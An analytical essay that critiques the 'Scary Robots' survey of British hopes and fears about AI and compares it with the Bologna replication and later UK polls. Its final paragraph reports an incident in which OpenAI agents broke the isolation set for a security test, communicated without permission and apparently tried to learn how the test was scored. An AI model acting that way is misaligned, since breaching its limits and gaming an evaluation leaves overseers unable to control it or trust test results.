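Cave and colleagues write that "most respondents" thought four of the narratives likely to come true. Their table shows that more people called these four likely than unlikely, but the highest figure is 48%, for Ease, and Uprising reaches only 30%. The researchers may have meant everyone who answered above the middle of the scale, including those who answered 6 or 7, but they don't publish that figure.

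Cave and colleagues make a bigger overstatement in the conclusion, where they write that, in some countries at least, most people find drawbacks even in the hopeful narratives. Among the four hopes, concern was highest for Dominance (34%), followed by Gratification (30%). A majority may have been concerned about at least one hope, but the paper doesn't report this. Concern passed half only for two of the fears, Obsolescence and Alienation, and both figures were 51%, too close to half to be sure of a majority.

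"Scary Robots" also concludes that the UK public has a "markedly negative view" of AI. Averaged over all eight statements, 35% of people were concerned and 14% were excited. But half of the statements describe something bad, and it would be odd if people were excited about those. For the four hopes alone, the averages are about 25% concerned and 21% excited. People were not enthusiastic, but a list with six hopes and two fears would have produced a much more positive overall result from the same public.

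### Whether the answers support the pairs

Respondents saw the eight statements separately, but Cave and colleagues argue that the answers still provide some evidence for the pairs. Their first reason is that people were about equally familiar with the hope and the fear in each pair. The gap in familiarity was 2 points for Ease and Obsolescence, 4 for Gratification and Alienation, 6 for Immortality and Inhumanity, and 14 for Dominance and Uprising.

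The total falls to 20 if Immortality is paired with Alienation and Gratification with Inhumanity, and the other two pairs are kept. Of the 24 ways to match four hopes with four fears, this is the only one that beats the original pairing, but a random pairing would have a one in twelve chance of doing at least as well as the original. The wording of the statements also helps the original pairing, since two of its pairs put the extreme statements together and the best-known pair is about automation on both sides.

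Even identical percentages would be little evidence that the same people had heard of both a hope and its paired fear. If 20% of people have heard of Alienation and 16% of Gratification, the smaller group could fall entirely within the larger one or entirely outside it.

In their second argument, Cave and colleagues suggest that many people see a single scenario behind each pair, such as AI taking over more jobs, and that their feelings about it depend on their own predispositions, however the survey frames it. The survey's figures count against this, at least as a description of most people. Concern was 38 points higher for Obsolescence (51%) than for Ease (13%). In the other pairs, concern was 11 to 21 points higher for the fear than for the hope. Framing evidently mattered a great deal, though some respondents may still have seen both sides.

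"Scary Robots" also treats the high levels of concern as support for the claim in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* that each hope is inherently unstable. But concern would be just as high if people disliked AI because they distrusted technology companies, and that distrust would not be evidence of how any hope leads to its fear.

A proper test would compare each person's answers. If the pairs are real to people, someone's answer on Gratification should predict their answer on Alienation better than it predicts their answer on Inhumanity or Uprising. People who worry about one thing to do with AI tend to worry about everything else, so a positive correlation within a pair would mean little unless it were stronger than the correlations between pairs. *Study Report* (Travis M.), a US survey of 403 people from October 2025, found that all 16 concerns it tested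 were positively correlated, including worries as different as job losses and the suffering of AI systems. The average correlation was 0.48. Cave and colleagues must have had the data to check whether the pairs hold, but they published only totals. *Minding the gap(s)* (Sartori and Bocca, 2022), which put similar statements to people at an Italian university, reports no correlations within pairs either.

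The scale is a further obstacle because it runs from concerned to excited. A person who feels both strongly has to choose one end or the middle, along with people who don't care. *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, a study of college students' attitudes to ChatGPT, describes an established questionnaire in which positive and negative attitudes to AI form two separate factors. Separate scales for concern and excitement about each statement would have suited the theory much better, since its pairs are based on the idea that hope and fear go together.

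Some newer evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, based on interviews with users of its AI model Claude, reports that hope and alarm coexisted in the same people. One lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read without help. The interviewees already used one company's product. The lawyer's fear of losing a skill also differs from the fear of unemployment and from the other three fears in the framework.

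### Why two of the hopes worried people

Cave and colleagues found the reaction to Dominance easy to understand. They suggest that, besides the general fear of powerful weapons, people may feel they have no control over what the military does, or may object to machines that choose whom to kill. The reaction to Gratification puzzled them more, because they had considered a perfect friend "wholly positive" on its face. They attribute it to respondents seeing the loneliness behind the friendly wording, and cite written answers in which people worried about machines replacing humans.

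But by the time respondents rated the perfect friend, they had already read all eight statements in the question about what they had heard, including the one about preferring AI to people. They did not have to think of that fear themselves, and putting the statements in random order doesn't prevent this. There are also other reasons to dislike a machine that is always listening and ready for one's every desire, and some respondents will have thought of privacy or sex.

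To show that the fear of Alienation was responsible, researchers would need to give some people only the hopes and others all eight statements, then ask both groups to explain their answers. If concern about the perfect friend stayed near 30% among people who hadn't seen the Alienation statement, and those concerned mostly cited losing human company, that would support the authors' explanation.

The survey's data could help test whether people worried about smarter weapons (Dominance) because they felt they had no control. If so, the 61.8% who felt unable to influence AI should have been more concerned about Dominance than everyone else. Cave and colleagues report that feeling powerless was unrelated to which narratives people had heard, but they don't report whether it was related to how worried people were.

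## How later studies used the framework and repeated the questions

Sartori and Bocca, at the University of Bologna, came closest to repeating the UK survey. They emailed a questionnaire to the university's students, professors and other staff, and 5,391 people completed it. They asked whether each of the eight hopes and fears concerned or excited people, and whether it was likely to happen within 15 years. The UK survey's question on likelihood had no time limit.

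The project's partners ran similar surveys at Umeå University in Sweden and at Italy's National Research Council. According to the project page, AI4Europe's *What idea of AI?*, both had more trouble collecting responses. The page describes survey findings only from Bologna.

### The Bologna statements and results

The table gives the Bologna statements, slightly shortened, with the percentages of people who were concerned about each one and who thought it likely. "Degree" means a degree in computer science or information technology. "None" means no university course in the field and no programming experience.

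| Narrative | "AI could..." | Concerned: women / men | Concerned: none / degree | Likely: women / men | Likely: none / degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | revolutionise treatments and drugs to the point of living forever | 77 / 64 | 75 / 57 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Inhumanity ("Dehumanization") | improve our bodies until we are very similar to bionic machines | 90 / 72 | 88 / 69 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 35 |
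| Ease ("Freedom") | make daily life easier, free from routine chores | 25 / 21 | 25 / 19 | 69 / 61 | 65 / 70 |
| Obsolescence | replace the need for people in work, relationships and social activities | 93 / 81 | 91 / 78 | 64 / 54 | 62 / 51 |
| Gratification | become our friend, listen when we need it and fulfil our desires | 55 / 52 | 55 / 52 | 70 / 64 | 68 / 65 |
| Alienation | respond so well to our needs that we prefer AI to human interaction | 97 / 91 | 96 / 92 | 72 / 59 | 69 / 60 |
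| Dominance | bolster diplomacy and the military with safer information and smarter weapons | 79 / 78 | 79 / 77 | 65 / 61 | 64 / 60 |
| Uprising | make computers so powerful and autonomous that they no longer need human control | 90 / 81 | 88 / 83 | 29 / 18 | 27 / 19 |

Some of the Bologna survey's wording differs from the British version in ways that matter. The British survey described a "perfect friend" ready to meet "our every desire", while the Bologna survey described only a friend. The Dominance statement also mentions diplomacy and safer information, which sound more benign than weapons. The Obsolescence statement still combines jobs with relationships, so the Bologna figures don't measure fear of unemployment any better than the British ones.

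The uprising statement is stronger in the Bologna version. The British statement was only about computers becoming more powerful than people, while the Bologna one adds that they would be autonomous and no longer need human control. The added wording is also ambiguous, since a machine may no longer need control simply because it is reliable, as a modern lift no longer needs an operator.

More women than men were concerned about every statement, with gaps ranging from 1 percentage point for Dominance to 18 for Inhumanity. Training may account for some of the difference, because fewer of the women in Bologna had computing degrees, and Sartori and Bocca publish no analysis that separates the effects of gender and training. Attitudes to AI don't fully explain the difference, because among people strongly in favour of developing AI further, 81% of women and 60% of men were concerned about Inhumanity.

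Among these supporters, women were slightly more often excited than men about Ease (91% against 87%) and Dominance (31% against 28%), and equally excited about Gratification. On Ease, Sartori and Bocca suggest that women, who do more of the housework and caring, see more to gain from a machine that helps at home. They base this on written answers from women on the staff.

People with computing degrees were much less concerned than others about Inhumanity and Immortality, but almost as concerned about Alienation (92% against 96%). That makes sense if Alienation is mostly a fear about how other people will behave, because a computing degree gives no special knowledge of that.

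In their Bologna study, Sartori and Bocca write that 3 respondents in 10 found Uprising plausible, but their own figures for women and men imply about 24%. The higher figure would have matched the British result of 30%.

### Comparing Bologna with Britain

Concern about Alienation was about 94% among Italians and 51% among the British, but most of that difference probably comes from the scoring. The UK survey counted about 41% of the answers on Alienation as neither concerned nor excited, while the Bologna study seems to have had no such middle group. In its results for Immortality, 695 women were excited and 2,342 were concerned, which accounts for practically all the women. The two groups also account for practically all the men, and the same is true for the other seven statements.

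One way round this is to leave out the British middle group and calculate what share of the remaining people were concerned. The two surveys' results are then close for three of the fears: Inhumanity (83% in the UK, 82% in Bologna), Uprising (87% and 86%) and Obsolescence (86% and 88%). They differ most for Immortality (46% and 71%) and Gratification (73% and 54%). The comparison is rough because nobody knows which way the British middle group would have leaned if pressed.

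The milder wording could explain why an AI friend worried fewer people in Bologna. The difference on Immortality is harder to explain because the two statements are almost the same. For the missing middle group to account for the whole difference, more than nine in ten of the Britons in it would have had to lean towards concern. The youth of the Italian sample doesn't explain it either, since the youngest people in Bologna were slightly less worried about Immortality than the oldest.

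Sartori and Bocca describe their results on Ease and Gratification as in line with the British ones, except that their respondents viewed Gratification more warmly. But their respondents also rated Alienation among the most likely of the eight, while only 18% in the UK had called it likely. The 15-year limit makes this more surprising, because a deadline should normally lower people's expectations that something will happen.

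These figures can't be generalized to Italy's population, because 77% of the sample was under 30 and 42% already had a degree. Sartori and Bocca acknowledge that the sample is not representative and say they ran the survey as a first step, without external funding.

One advantage of having no middle group is that the totals are enough to calculate the minimum share of respondents who held two views at once. About 77% were excited about Ease and 88% were concerned about Obsolescence, so at least 65% were both. By the same arithmetic, at least 40% were excited about having an AI friend and concerned about people coming to prefer AI. Many people evidently held a hope and its paired fear together, which the published British totals could not show. But this is weak support for the pairs themselves, because the minimum overlap between Ease and Alienation, which Cave and Dihal don't pair, is even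 higher, at 71%.

The Bologna results are also a reason to be careful with the word "negative". Most respondents were concerned about seven of the eight statements, yet four in five had a positive opinion of AI. Sartori and Bocca write of a "wary public" and connect their findings to "AI anxiety", but people can approve of a technology and still dislike most of the extreme possibilities on a list. Cave and colleagues concluded that the British had a markedly negative view of AI from responses to such a list, without a general question for comparison.

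### Other uses of the two works

Schepman and Rodway, two psychologists at the University of Chester, drew on the UK survey when they built a general measure of attitudes to AI. For *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, they wrote 16 positive and 16 negative statements based on themes in earlier research, and tested them in May 2019 on 99 working people in the UK. The answers formed separate positive and negative scales, unlike the single scale in the UK survey. The psychologists kept little of the framework because they wanted statements, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", that were not tied to any particular use of AI. A person's score therefore can't show whether they are thinking of weapons or of friendship.

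*Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) applies the framework to films including *The Terminator*, *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*. Baker finds most of the categories in most of the films, but uses some of them differently from Cave and Dihal. In *Blade Runner*, Baker connects Immortality to artificial workers who live for only four years, whereas Cave and Dihal's hope is that people will live longer. In *The Matrix*, Baker uses Alienation for the anguish of characters who discover that their world is a simulation. Cave and Dihal used it for the fear that people would no longer need each other.

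Baker's reading of *Minority Report* is the least convincing. Baker finds all four fears in the film, but mostly describes constant surveillance and a man accused of a crime he hasn't committed, neither of which fits obviously into any of the eight categories. If a critic can find all four fears in such a film, the categories are so loose that a good fit is only weak evidence for them.

Baker's summary of Cave and Dihal's article explains more about how they chose the 300 works than the article's abstract does. They included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, along with older fiction that was still in print or regarded as classic, and then checked whether their categories also fitted much earlier stories about intelligent machines. Choosing films by their takings is a sensible way to find the stories most people have seen, but it also favours expensive spectacle, which may be one reason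 why the categories include armed robots but not biased software.

Other researchers have looked for what the familiar stories leave out. In the summer of 2020, one team interviewed 25 scholars interested in the future of AI, who complained that the usual stories present it either as a threat or as the answer to everything. They wanted more stories about ordinary life and about what people would like AI to do. A survey of the public might find different gaps. The Global AI Narratives project studied how other regions imagine AI, which the Bologna survey could not do because its list came from English-language stories.

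### Citations that confuse the texts with the survey

Several later authors conflate the two works. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) write that Cave, Coughlan and Dihal examined narratives in the UK and "identified four optimistic and four pessimistic themes". In fact, the survey took its eight themes from Cave and Dihal's framework. Brauner and colleagues also write that only two of the narratives highlight benefits over risks. Four do so by design, but only two excited more people than they worried.

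Schepman and Rodway go further and describe the narratives as "produced by a representative sample of the UK population", although the survey's researchers wrote the eight statements. Schepman and Rodway also list the survey among qualitative studies. Respondents wrote some answers of their own, but nearly all of the survey's results are percentages.

Sartori and Bocca make the opposite mistake, crediting the British survey results to Cave and Dihal's article, which reported no survey of the public. They describe that article as extracting the most common visions "among the public".

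Errors like these make the evidence look stronger than it is. The survey showed respondents eight sentences, and most people recognised at least one. If the British public had instead produced the eight themes independently, their agreement with three hundred books and films would be strong confirmation of the framework.

Brauner and colleagues' own study is better designed to measure mixed feelings. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 short scenarios separately for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts expected more of the scenarios to happen, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. That difference is a reason not to treat expert opinion as a neutral standard for judging whether the public's fears are exaggerated.

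### British attitudes since the survey

No later British poll appears to have repeated the eight statements, so there is no direct measure of how opinion on them has changed. The available surveys cover particular uses of AI, or AI in general.

The most detailed later study is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel answered questions about eight uses of AI, including driverless cars, cancer detection and chatbots for mental health. The researchers asked about benefits and concerns separately and found plenty of both. For example, driverless cars were the least popular of the eight uses, but 63% of people saw better accessibility as a benefit.

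Six of the uses had also been in the institutes' 2022/23 survey. Perceived benefits had mostly held steady since then, while concern had risen. Benefits had outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in the earlier survey, but did so for only three in the new one. The increase in concern was especially large, from 44% to 59% of people, for AI that assesses whether people qualify for welfare, a use that a survey based on famous stories would have missed. Only 18% had heard of it, compared with 93% for driverless cars.

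The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that about two-thirds of its respondents (65%) said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were procedures for appealing against its decisions. Such procedures would give people some of the control that respondents to the BBC's survey had felt they lacked. This control is more modest than the power to stop an uprising, but a government could provide it.

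*Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports the fourth round of the government's own annual survey. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, says it had over 5,000 respondents and quotes the finding that awareness of AI was now universal but concerns dominated. In the BBC's survey, 15% of people either hadn't heard of AI or weren't sure.

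By 2026 public opinion of AI was unfavourable. The polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 people in April for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London. Of those questioned, 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Women were again less favourable, with 18% calling it positive for humanity compared with 30% of men.

The same poll found 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but this is not comparable with the 51% who were concerned about Obsolescence in the earlier survey. The 2026 question was only about jobs, and its answers had no midpoint apart from "don't know". The 69% includes 28% who were "very worried" and 41% who were "somewhat worried". Many of the "somewhat worried" might have chosen a 4 or 5 on the older scale and so not counted as concerned.

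Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI: the growing UK pushback*, used a June 2026 poll of 2,055 adults to study how people act on their doubts about AI. They report that attitudes have become more negative over three years and that people are deliberately limiting their use of AI. Generation Z, the youngest adults, use it more regularly than older generations but are also more likely to limit their use. Most people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. King's College London, announcing the findings, reported that 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 63% for the National Health Service.

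### "Quite detached from the reality of the technology"

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal warned that perceptions of AI may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology" and can still influence how people develop and regulate it. Sartori and Bocca repeated the point in 2022 and treated belief in Inhumanity and Uprising as a sign of this detachment. But their respondents were making a 15-year prediction, and most of that period is still to come. The technology has also changed a good deal since 2019, and three of the British statements are worth checking against it.

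The fear that AI will replace people at work now has some basis, though not on the scale people imagine. In an April 2026 poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 32% of the public thought AI was already mainly replacing workers rather than helping them. Of 506 employers, 15% said this was happening in their own organisation and 54% said AI was mainly assisting staff. Employers may prefer to say that AI assists staff, and they may not count a job they never advertised as a replacement. AI has not made human workers redundant in general, but employers expect more replacement within five years (23%).

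The romantic relationships in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) show that an AI friend that listens at any hour also exists. It falls short of the perfect friend in the British statement, if only because the company behind it can still withdraw it, as some people in the study feared.

The hardest statement to judge is that computers might become "more powerful than us", because Cave and colleagues didn't specify what kind of power they meant. In its August 2026 investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluation group METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test, but had communicated without permission. This was a real loss of control, and nobody could have cited a similar case in 2019. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test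 was scored, and they were not attempting to overthrow anyone.
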